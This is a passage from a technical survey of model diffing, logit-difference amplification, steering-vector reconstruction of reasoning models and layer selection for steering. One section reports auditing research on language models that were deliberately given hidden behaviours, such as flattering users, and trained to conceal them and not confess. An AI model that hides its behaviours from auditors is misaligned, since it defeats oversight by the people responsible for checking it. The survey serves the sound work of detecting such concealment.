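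A logit difference from one model family can also improve a model from another. With a mapping between the two vocabularies, the difference from a small Qwen model raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 15%. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B and improved its average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks by a relative 24.5%.

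### The sign and zero point of α

These methods use similar formulas, but α doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Brzozowski and colleagues call the amplification strength β and use α for the cut-off in their token filter.

| Method | Setting of 0 | Setting of −1 | Settings that exaggerate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (α) | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Above 0 |
| Brzozowski and colleagues (β) | Fine-tuned model | Base model | Above 0 |
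| ALE (α) | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Below −1 |
| Logit grafting (α) | Large model unchanged | Large model with the difference subtracted | Above 0 |

An LDA setting of α is equivalent to an ALE setting of −(α + 1), so Goodfire's 0.3 becomes −1.3. Someone who put 0.3 into ALE's formula would move the predictions away from the fine-tuned model's and could conclude that fine-tuning had introduced no unwanted behaviour.

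Even within one convention, the same α changes a model more if fine-tuning altered it more. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tuned versions of one model. The versions' failure rates followed different curves when plotted against α but nearly the same curve when plotted against KL divergence from the base model.

### Whether narrow test models are too easy to read

Most successes in identifying training topics come from models trained on thousands of similar documents about one subject. The ADL paper argues that such models are poor stand-ins for realistic fine-tuning. When every training document shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring that theme, which leaves a trace in its predictions on unrelated text.

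They tested this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the ADL direction with the base model's values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models, and predictions on web text improved in two. Adding one web text for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

Diff Mining's results on diluted training data partly answer this objection. But they come from Qwen3 1.7B, where some relevant tokens had already survived dilution in the ADL experiments. In the same experiments, the trace disappeared in Llama 3.2 1B at the lowest dilution tested, though the model also learned the false facts less well.

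The 52-bias model is better evidence, because its developers had trained it to conceal what it had learned. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of difficult cases, built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Its models were given hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess them. Some learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and others from transcripts demonstrating it. The models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after the training against confession.

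*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on AuditBench's 56 models. The first, which keeps only the dominant direction of the change in weights, did much better than earlier methods on models trained on descriptions of a behaviour, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on transcripts of it. The second, which amplifies logit differences, performed about as well overall. A comparison of logits can pick up the words that descriptions of a behaviour repeat, but transcripts of a model flattering its users may never contain the word "flattery".

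## Rebuilding a fine-tuned model by steering its base model

If researchers correctly identify what fine-tuning changed, they should be able to add those changes to the base model and get the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Logit grafting comes close to this, but it adds a full list of logit differences at every token, which does little to explain what the model learned. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from a few steering vectors, each tied to a recognisable kind of step, such as doing a calculation or stating an answer. They call this constructive model diffing.

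This method separates the difference between the two models into the reasoning steps and their timing. Steering vectors produce the steps in the base model, and the reasoning model determines when to use them. If the steered base model then performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, training probably taught the model when to use skills it already had.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, made by applying RLVR directly to pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Four are R1-Distill models, trained with SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

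### Building the hybrid model

1. Sort the sentences that the reasoning model writes into categories.
2. Replay the reasoning model's responses through the base model and mark the disagreement positions.
3. Label each of those positions with a category.
4. Train one steering vector per category, and a small network that sets the steering strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token at those positions.
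5. Let the base model write, and steer it only where the two models disagree.

For step 1, Venhoff and colleagues collected 430,122 sentences from answers to MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and averaged the model's activations over each sentence. They then trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each average from at most three directions. Sparse autoencoders normally have far more directions than the activation has entries, but these had only 5 to 50, so each direction had to capture a major way in which sentences differ. In effect, the autoencoders sorted the sentences into categories, and the final versions used 5 to 15 of them.

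A language model read example sentences from each category and gave the category a name. The names for the smallest ORZ model include "Arithmetic Computation" and "Answer Declarations". As a check, a person named the 15 categories of the 7-billion-parameter ORZ model without seeing the existing names. Eight of the names matched, six matched partly and one did not. Five autoencoders trained from different random starting points also found mostly the same categories, with an average match of 93% between any two.

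The text for step 2 came from the reasoning model's responses to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. A position counted as a disagreement if the base model's most probable token differed from the token in the text. Because the responses were sampled, the disagreements include some positions where both models had the same most probable token but a different token was sampled.

At a disagreement position in category c, the steered residual stream is

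h' = h + α(h, c) · v_c

Here v_c is the category's vector, and α(h, c) is the steering strength the network computes from the base model's activation h. Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the reasoning model's token. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and it falls to 0.9 if steering raises the probability to 0.40. The strength network has many more parameters than the vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 15 vectors contain about 23,000 numbers, while the network's first layer alone has nearly 790,000 weights.

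As the hybrid model answers a question, the base model and the reasoning model both process the response so far. The base model is steered only when the two disagree on the next token, a rule called disagreement gating. When they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added. The base model generates every token, whereas in cross-sampling the stronger model's tokens go directly into the text.

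### Gap recovered

To score a hybrid, Venhoff and colleagues calculated how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models it closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

The table shows this calculation for Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last benchmark contains 1,000 more problems from the same collection as MATH500.

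| Benchmark | Base | Hybrid | ORZ-32B | Calculation | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 26.0 / 27.7 | 94% |
| MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 20.7 / 34.7 | 60% |
| Further MATH problems | 65.7% | 80.6% | 95.9% | 14.9 / 30.2 | 49% |

Two other reasoning models in the study also started from Qwen2.5-32B, which makes the training methods easier to compare. All three reasoning models had similar accuracy, but the hybrids did not:

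| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered on the three benchmarks | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94%, 60%, 49% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 32%, 15%, 13% | 23–24% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29%, 14%, 16% | 22–29% |

Steering at about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the gap across the four ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the four distilled models, but that matches the average over only GSM8K and MATH500. They calculated the 76% over all three benchmarks, which gives about 8.5% for the distilled models. The two smallest distilled models recovered almost nothing, and some of their hybrids did worse than the base model.

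The ICML 2026 version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing skills, while distillation installs new ones. It also cites the much lower training loss that the vectors reached for the ORZ models. That result and the low recovery for distilled models would also follow if distillation moved the model's predictions further from the base model's. In the Qwen Pilot Team's replays, SFT promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three more often than RLVR did. One vector per category can more easily change a close choice than produce a word the base model would hardly ever write, even if that word is only a matter of style. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery may reflect the limits of their vectors.

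Gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. The hybrid for ORZ-0.5B recovered 107% of a gap of under 10 points on the further MATH problems, so it scored slightly higher than the reasoning model. The hybrids used greedy decoding, whereas the reasoning models sampled their answers, so the decoding rule may account for some of the difference. Because the measure compares only accuracy, a hybrid could recover 100% of the gap while writing quite different text from the reasoning model.

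### Removing one part at a time

Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by replacing them with random choices. They did this for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH500.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered in the two models |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% in both |
| Random category at each steered position | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
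| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% (1.5B) and 28% (32B) |

A negative figure means the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model. The test with random vectors left the positions, categories and strength network intact, so its failure shows that the trained directions matter. The choice of positions also matters, but less for the larger model, which still recovered over a quarter of the gap when steered at random positions.

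### How much help the reasoning model gives

The reasoning model runs throughout generation to determine where to steer and which category to use, and its responses were the training target for the vectors and the strength network. The base model therefore could not achieve the hybrid's accuracy alone, and the hybrid takes more compute to run than the reasoning model.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens with so few vectors can't convey enough information to reveal the answers. In principle it could, since three choices among 15 categories have 3,375 possible outcomes, more than enough to specify a three-digit answer. But the vectors seem unlikely to encode answers in practice, because the model uses the same few vectors for every problem.

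A more serious concern is that the reasoning model helps with timing. Steering switches on exactly when the base model is about to write something the reasoning model would not, so the hybrid gets a warning at each potential mistake. The random-vector test shows that this warning is useless when the steering vector is meaningless. It doesn't show how well the base model would do with the warning and a simpler response, such as taking its second most likely token. That would be a good control, since reinforcement learning often promotes that token. Another would be to replace the reasoning model's signal with a classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If the hybrid still worked, those activations would contain enough information to time the steps.

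Steering changed how Qwen2.5-32B responded to a MATH500 problem that asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Without steering, the model gave a wrong answer. When steered with ORZ-32B's timing, it first arrived at 1, wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", and tried particular values until it reached the correct answer, 17, from a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1.

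### Two prompts for one response

The base and hybrid models received a bare prompt, with the question after "Q:" and then "A:" for the model to continue. The reasoning models received their usual chat template and an instruction to reason step by step. The ORZ prompt also told the model to put its answer inside special tags. A reasoning model and its base model therefore shared only the tokens of the response.

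Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering vectors. The base and hybrid models had the same prompt, so it can't explain why the hybrid did better. But a more helpful prompt might have raised the base model's score and narrowed the gap.

The different prompts may also have caused some of the disagreements. ORZ-0.5B's prompt explained how to present an answer, but the base model's prompt did not. "Answer Declarations" accounted for 28% to 32% of the steered positions for that pair on GSM8K and MATH500, so some of the steering may have made up for the missing instruction. Running the base model on the same responses with the ORZ prompt would show how many disagreements remain.

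### The October 2025 version

The first version of the paper reported very different results. Its main result was that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap while steering 12% of tokens, and its conclusion covered reasoning models in general. Four of its five pairs used distilled models and the fifth used QwQ-32B. In the final version, the hybrids for all of these models recovered little of the gap. The table compares the GSM8K results.

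| Reasoning model | Gap in accuracy, October 2025 | Gap recovered, October 2025 | Gap in accuracy, final version | Gap recovered, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0 points | 0% | 16.8 points | −3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 45.6 points | 56% | 48.7 points | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 3.4 points | 65% | 19.9 points | 22% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 2.2 points | 82% | 28.2 points | 32% |
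| QwQ-32B | 3.8 points | 58% | 28.2 points | 29% |

For the three largest models, the change comes partly from the baseline. Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the October version and about 69.5% in the final version. The October hybrid therefore had only a small gap to close, and its gain of 1.8 points recovered 82% of it. The final hybrid for R1-Distill-32B gained 9.0 points, but its gap was much larger. The 23-point difference between the two baseline scores shows how much the result depends on the set-up.

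The baseline can't explain the result for R1-Distill-8B, because the gap was about the same size in both versions. The training method also changed. The October version trained each vector to reproduce whole sentences, and added a general vector trained on complete responses to capture habits such as writing in the first person. The final version trained only category vectors and the strength network, at disagreement positions. The October hybrid raised Llama 3.1 8B from 37.8% to 63.4%. This suggests that steering can recover more from a distilled model than the 11% in the final version, and it weakens the claim that distillation teaches skills the base model lacks.

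The grouping of the models also changed between the two versions. An earlier ICML abstract for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* listed five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones, presumably with QwQ-32B in the first group. Including QwQ-32B in that group would lower the group's average in the final version from 76% to about 65%, still far above the average for the distilled models.

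### Training a steering vector with reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes a way to reproduce the effect of RLVR without a second model. The experimenters froze the model's weights and trained only one vector, which they added to the output of one layer at every token.

The vector starts at zero. At each training step, the steered model writes 16 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, and a program grades them. As in GRPO, the update makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable.

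The experimenters trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For comparison, they also trained vectors at all layers together and fine-tuned all the weights. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with answers sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
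|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Best single-layer vector | 40.1% (layer 16) | 24.7% (layer 9) |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The best single vector recovered 87% of the gap for Qwen (25.8 of 29.5 points) and 88% for Llama. Choosing the best of about 30 layers by benchmark score inflates these figures slightly, but many other layers did nearly as well. In Qwen, every layer's vector scored between 35% and 40%, except at the last layer and layers 23 and 24, where normalization limited the effect.

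Some of the gain comes from making the model less random. With greedy decoding, the base models scored 24.8% and 21.5% without any training. For Llama, switching to greedy decoding achieves two-thirds of what full fine-tuning does under sampling. The researchers suggest that a single vector can't narrow the next-token distribution as much as vectors at every layer can. Under greedy decoding, several of the single-layer Qwen vectors did as well as the full set.

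These results cast some doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to act. A vector added at every token contains no information about when to act. If it recovers most of the gain from reinforcement learning, the base model must already supply much of the timing, because the same vector has different effects in different contexts. However, the two studies used different base models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already had extensive mathematical training.

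### Why most layers end in a similar shift

Steering vectors at very different depths give similar accuracy. One possible explanation is that the intervening layers transform an early vector into a later layer's own vector. To test this, the experimenters measured how steering at one layer changed the residual stream at every later layer.

The shift caused by a steering vector did not turn into the vectors trained at later layers. In Qwen, the shift from the layer 10 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, but only 0.18 with layer 16's and 0.09 with layer 19's. The shift also became less consistent from token to token as it moved through the network, then more consistent again near the output. At layers 14 and 15, the experimenters trained extra vectors that had to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Each did worse than the one before, so these layers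 don't seem to have many equally good steering directions.

However, steering at any two Qwen layers other than the last changed the final residual stream in similar directions on average, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. This is probably because every vector is trained to make the same model more likely to write correct answers, and the layers above it convert its effect into whatever change in the final predictions achieves that.

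The last layer's vector makes the same change at every position because no later layers can vary its effect. That change had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the average shifts from the other layers.

### What the last-layer vector does to particular tokens

Because the last-layer vector acts almost directly on the logits, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it makes more likely. In Qwen, the top token was "To". The experimenters also measured how the vector changed next-token probabilities in responses to 1,000 problems. It again increased the probability of "To" the most, almost entirely at the first token of the response.

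The steering vector adds nearly the same amount to the logit of "To" at every position, but this affects the prediction mainly where "To" is already plausible, usually at the start of a solution rather than in the middle of an equation.

To check that the opening mattered, the experimenters added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the base model without steering. Its accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. The pattern in Llama was similar but weaker, with "Step" as the favoured opening. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also steered later tokens, where it wasn't needed.

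If one word can add 10 points, the measured gap between a base model and its reasoning version may depend heavily on how the base model begins its answers. This is a reason to be cautious about Venhoff and colleagues' bare prompt, although they didn't test Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Testing the unsteered model with a few fixed openings would give a fairer baseline for any hybrid.

### One layer earlier

Steering the second-to-last layer of Qwen raised accuracy further, to 36.9%. Only one layer remains to process the vector, so adding the vector at different points inside that layer shows which parts used it. Adding it after the whole layer gave about the same accuracy as the last-layer vector. Adding it after the attention heads but before the feed-forward network kept more than half of the gain.

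The rest of the gain came through a single attention head, which passed a fixed, transformed copy of the vector to the feed-forward network. An attention head averages the values from the positions it reads, with weights that add up to 1, so adding the same vector to every value shifts the average by that vector whatever the weights are. The gain did not come from changing which earlier tokens the head attends to. A new vector trained at the point just after attention scored 38.8%, so attention wasn't needed.

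Besides "To", this vector favoured words that continue the work. In one response it replaced "solution" with "calculations", which may stop the model from finishing too early. It also favoured line breaks and the symbol that begins a Python comment. In Llama, a vector trained after attention also matched the original, but no single head accounted for the rest of the gain.

### Moving vectors between related models

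The experimenters also trained vectors at every layer of one model and inserted them into a related one. They divided the gain by the gain from the recipient's own vectors, so a score of 1 means the transferred vectors worked equally well. Vectors from the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in its instruction-tuned version, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.74 in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. These scores suggest that fine-tuning left many of the useful directions in place.

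Other transfers failed. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored −0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This score is relative to the gain from the recipient's own vectors, which was only three points, so the loss was only about one point.

The prompt format also mattered. Vectors from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.74 in the instruction-tuned version when both models used the plain-text template from the vectors' training. When the instruction-tuned model used its template from the main experiments, its accuracy was 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them.

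## Choosing the layer to steer

The effect of steering can depend on the layer, even when the steering vectors are made the same way. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards conscientiousness at different layers. Steering at early layers left the model's answers almost unchanged, at layer 15 it improved them, and at some other layers it made them worse than no steering.

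The best layer to steer usually lies between the earliest and latest layers, but its position depends on the model, the behaviour and how the vector was made. The vector is a difference between average activations, so if it comes from a layer where the model doesn't yet represent the concept, it contains little beyond the wording of the examples. If the layer is too late, few layers remain to turn the shift into behaviour that suits the context.

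### A layer scan

The direct way to find the layer is to try them. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four chat models, using questions with two possible answers. The score B is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, counting only the two options. The scan goes as follows:

1. Compute a CAA vector at every layer from one set of questions.
2. On a second set, steer at each layer in turn with α = 1 and then α = −1, and record B each time.
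3. Find the layer with the largest gap, B at α = 1 minus B at α = −1, and take the nine layers centred on it.
4. At each of these nine layers, test nine strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, including zero.
5. For each layer, record the largest rise in B at any positive strength and the largest fall at any negative strength.
6. Choose the layer where the rise and the fall add up to the most.

In a 32-layer model this takes 118 different steered runs for each behaviour, compared with 256 for testing all eight non-zero strengths at every layer. However, it can miss a layer that responds only at α = 2, because that layer may look ineffective in step 2 and the later steps test only layers within four of the winning layer.

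Adding the effects in the two directions also favours layers that can both raise and lower B. Suppose layer 12 can raise B by 0.20 and lower it by 0.05, while layer 14 can raise it by 0.14 and lower it by 0.15. The scan selects layer 14, but layer 12 is better for someone who only wants more of the behaviour.

The table shows the layers that Raj selected, numbered from 0. Depth is the layer number divided by the number of the last layer.

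| Model | Layers in model | Selected layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer to steer depended more on the model than on the behaviour. Six of the seven behaviours shared a best layer in Mistral, as did five of the seven in each of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Someone who has scanned a model for a few behaviours can therefore search a narrow band of layers first for the next one. But using Llama 2's best depth in Qwen2.5 would be off by several layers.

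Raj chose the layer based only on its effect on behaviour, and considered the damage to other abilities only later, when setting the strength. This procedure rules out a neighbouring layer with slightly less effect but much less damage. The vectors did keep their effect on new questions at the selected layers.

### Making strengths comparable across layers

A scan with the same α at every layer doesn't give every layer the same push, because the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream change with depth. Raj corrects for this with a relative strength:

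η = |α| × m / r

Here m is the common length of the rescaled steering vectors at that layer, and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream there.

For example, suppose the vectors have length 10 and the stream has length 50 at layer 8, and that these lengths are 12 and 150 at layer 24. An α of 1 then gives a relative strength of 0.20 at layer 8 but only 0.08 at layer 24. Matching the layer 8 strength at layer 24 would take an α of 2.5, which is outside the range that Raj tested.

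Raj's scan used the raw α and reported η for the chosen settings afterwards, so differences in dose could explain some of the differences between layers. In another experiment, Raj fixed η at 0.20 at seven depths in each model, steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. The average change in B, ignoring its sign, was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths, which suggests that dose isn't the whole explanation.

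Relative strength corrects only for length, and not for how sensitive the later layers are to each direction.

### Predicting the layer with the logit lens

Scanning the layers takes little compute when the model answers with one letter. It takes much more when every setting requires hundreds of full responses and another model to grade them, so several researchers have tried to predict the best layer without steering.

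*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens for this. The experiments start with prompts that have a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and score each layer ℓ by

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the top token of W · N(h(ℓ)) is the correct answer

where N is the model's final normalization and W is the unembedding matrix. In other words, A is how often the model would already be right if it stopped at layer ℓ. One ordinary run per prompt gives the score for every layer, with about 10% of extra computation.

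The score A was tested by steering models towards a chosen answer. The steering vector was the average activation on prompts with that answer minus the average on the other prompts, and the effect was the rise in the answer's probability. Across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between A and the effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for five kinds of prompt. In tests on four models with three of these kinds, it was between 0.66 and 0.93.

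Much of this correlation comes from depth. In Gemma, A was zero up to layer 15 for every kind of prompt and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24, and steering also worked only in late layers. Any other quantity that grows towards the output would also correlate with the steering effect. Controlling for layer number reduced the correlation over all five kinds of prompt from 0.78 to 0.51, though the size of the drop is only approximate because 0.78 is a rank correlation and 0.51 is an ordinary one. For geography alone, the controlled correlation was 0.37, which is not statistically significant.

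A comparison with simpler rules supports the same conclusion. The table shows the increase in the target's probability when Gemma 2 2B was steered at the layer each rule selected. The classifier rule selects the layer where a trained linear classifier best separates the two groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Best layer | Highest A, final layer excluded | Always the second-to-last layer | Best classifier accuracy |
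|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer with the logit lens gave the best layer or one almost as good every time, but always steering at the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. Excluding the final layer matters because the logit lens rule would otherwise select it for geography, where steering at that layer had 0.1% of its best effect.

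The classifier column is a poor guide to which layer to steer, because the classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. With 2,304 numbers per activation, it could nearly always find some direction that separated the groups, whether or not the later layers used that direction.

The logit lens may be more useful for deciding whether a concept is worth steering. In five models, the highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 pairs of opposites, such as Europe and Asia. Part of this correlation comes from pairs where both numbers were about zero. Without the pairs whose A never passed 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

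High accuracy under the logit lens doesn't guarantee that steering will work either. For odd and even numbers, A reached 0.27, but steering towards "odd" had almost no effect. The experimenters passed the steering vector through the output matrix and found that "odd" ranked below 13,000th, so the vector wasn't pushing towards the word it was meant to promote.

### Predicting the layer from the training examples

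The logit lens needs a single correct token, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have. Other predictors use only the activations already recorded to build the vector.

One way to choose the layer is by d′, the measure of separation that Braun used to predict which behaviours would respond to steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five behaviours in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved 97%.

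The layer with the highest d′ was sometimes a poor choice, which the median doesn't show. In Gemma 2 9B, steering at that layer raised the share of hallucinated answers from 0.32 to 0.72, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.96. The search also covered only layers 10 to 31, so it doesn't show whether d′ would be misleadingly high at very early layers.

Hundia and colleagues also tested free-form responses, which have no answer letter at which to record activations. They instead recorded at the last token before the response, recorded at the last token of the response, or averaged over the whole response. The top three layers by d′ achieved a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement, depending on which of these activations they used.

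Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, instead measured how closely activation differences agree at each layer. For each concept, they used five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer, all recorded at the last token of the prompt. A layer's alignment score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these differences, so it is high when they point in similar directions.

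The experiments used the alignment score to shorten a search in which an optimizer picks each new combination of layer and strength based on the results so far. For 20 concepts in three models, limiting the optimizer to the 15 layers with the best alignment cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The final quality changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average.

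The restriction noticeably hurt results in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, and the worst lost 10.8 points. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to measuring alignment at the end of the prompt but building the steering vectors from response tokens. For some concepts, these two sets of activations align at quite different layers. An experimenter can check for this mismatch before steering and search more layers if it appears.

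Some concepts were hard to steer at every layer. Their differences were consistent within a question but changed direction between questions, so the average didn't fit any question well. These concepts took more trials and reached lower scores.

Nguyen and colleagues score layers in nearly the opposite way. Their method, TopoSteer, treats each example's activation difference as a point and measures the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines that joins all the points. For points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the tree has lines of length 3 and 4, so the score is 7. After rescaling each entry of the activations to make layers comparable, TopoSteer selects the layer with the longest tree.

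Moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the tree, so the score doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector itself. It measures only how much the examples vary around that average. Suppose the two groups' averages are equally far apart at two layers, but the examples vary more at the second. The second layer has the lower d′ but the longer tree, so TopoSteer would select it. It's not obvious why more varied examples should make their average a better steering vector, and the main evidence for the method is its results.

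Those results are mixed. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the persona, over six personas with one steered layer. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds a measure of separation to a measure of how well the differences agree in direction. The last column shows results for TopoSteer when it uses only the directions of the differences.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | Separation only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
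|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

In the two largest Qwen models, a random layer did about as well as any method, because steering at any layer hardly changed the answers. The method mattered most in Qwen 3B, where only the one in the last column did much better than the unsteered model.

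The criterion in the "separation only" column ranks layers in nearly the same way as d′, yet choosing a layer by it did worse than choosing one at random in three of the five models. This seems to contradict Hundia and colleagues. One likely reason is that they chose the best of five strengths for each layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used an α of 1 everywhere, so a good layer that needed a higher strength would have looked bad.

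Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns from actual steering tests and can choose different layers for each prompt. W2S-Multi reached 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, averaged over one, two and three steered layers. It took 15.9 minutes to process all six personas and TopoSteer took 8.4, so predicting the layer with TopoSteer saved only 7.5 minutes.

### Patching

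Activation patching measures how much a change at each layer affects the output. The experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces the activations at one layer with those from a second input. If the output changes to match the second input's output, that layer carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, patched every layer and built its steering vectors at the layer with the largest effect.

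Activation patching needs a separate run for each layer. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate from the slope of the output measure L:

change in L ≈ u · (∂L/∂h)

Here u is the candidate steering vector for a layer, and ∂L/∂h is the gradient of L with respect to the residual stream at that layer. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this gradient at every layer.

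Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, before they built their hybrid models. They made vectors for four behaviors of reasoning models, such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, and rescaled each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer. They then estimated how much adding the vector just before the behavior appeared would change the next-token prediction, using KL divergence as L, and averaged the absolute effects over 500 responses.

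This formula gives an estimate of zero for every vector if L is the KL divergence from the model's own unsteered prediction, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero. The experimenter has to either measure the divergence from some other distribution or use the rule that KL is about half the variance of the logit differences. Averaging absolute effects also means that a vector can get a high score even if it pushes a prediction one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the rest.

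The layers that Venhoff and colleagues selected agree well with Raj's. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, they chose layer 12, a depth of about 0.39, for all four habits. In two Qwen-based models, they chose depths of about 0.51 to 0.67. Steering at these layers made the habits more or less frequent, as intended, on 50 new tasks.

Before choosing the layer with the highest score, they ruled out early layers, where the vectors were strongly correlated with token embeddings, because these layers mostly represent which word is present. Changing an early activation is close to changing the word itself, which is bound to affect the output, so a high patching score there is poor evidence that the layer represents the behaviour. *Conversations* (2025), which steered a model towards emotional support and emotional disclosure, also used attribution patching but chose layers 2 and 3.

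### Effects on unrelated prompts

The layer with the strongest effect on the target may also change the model's other behavior the most. Some selection procedures therefore reject any candidate that shifts predictions on harmless prompts beyond a KL divergence threshold. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 when they looked for the direction behind refusals.

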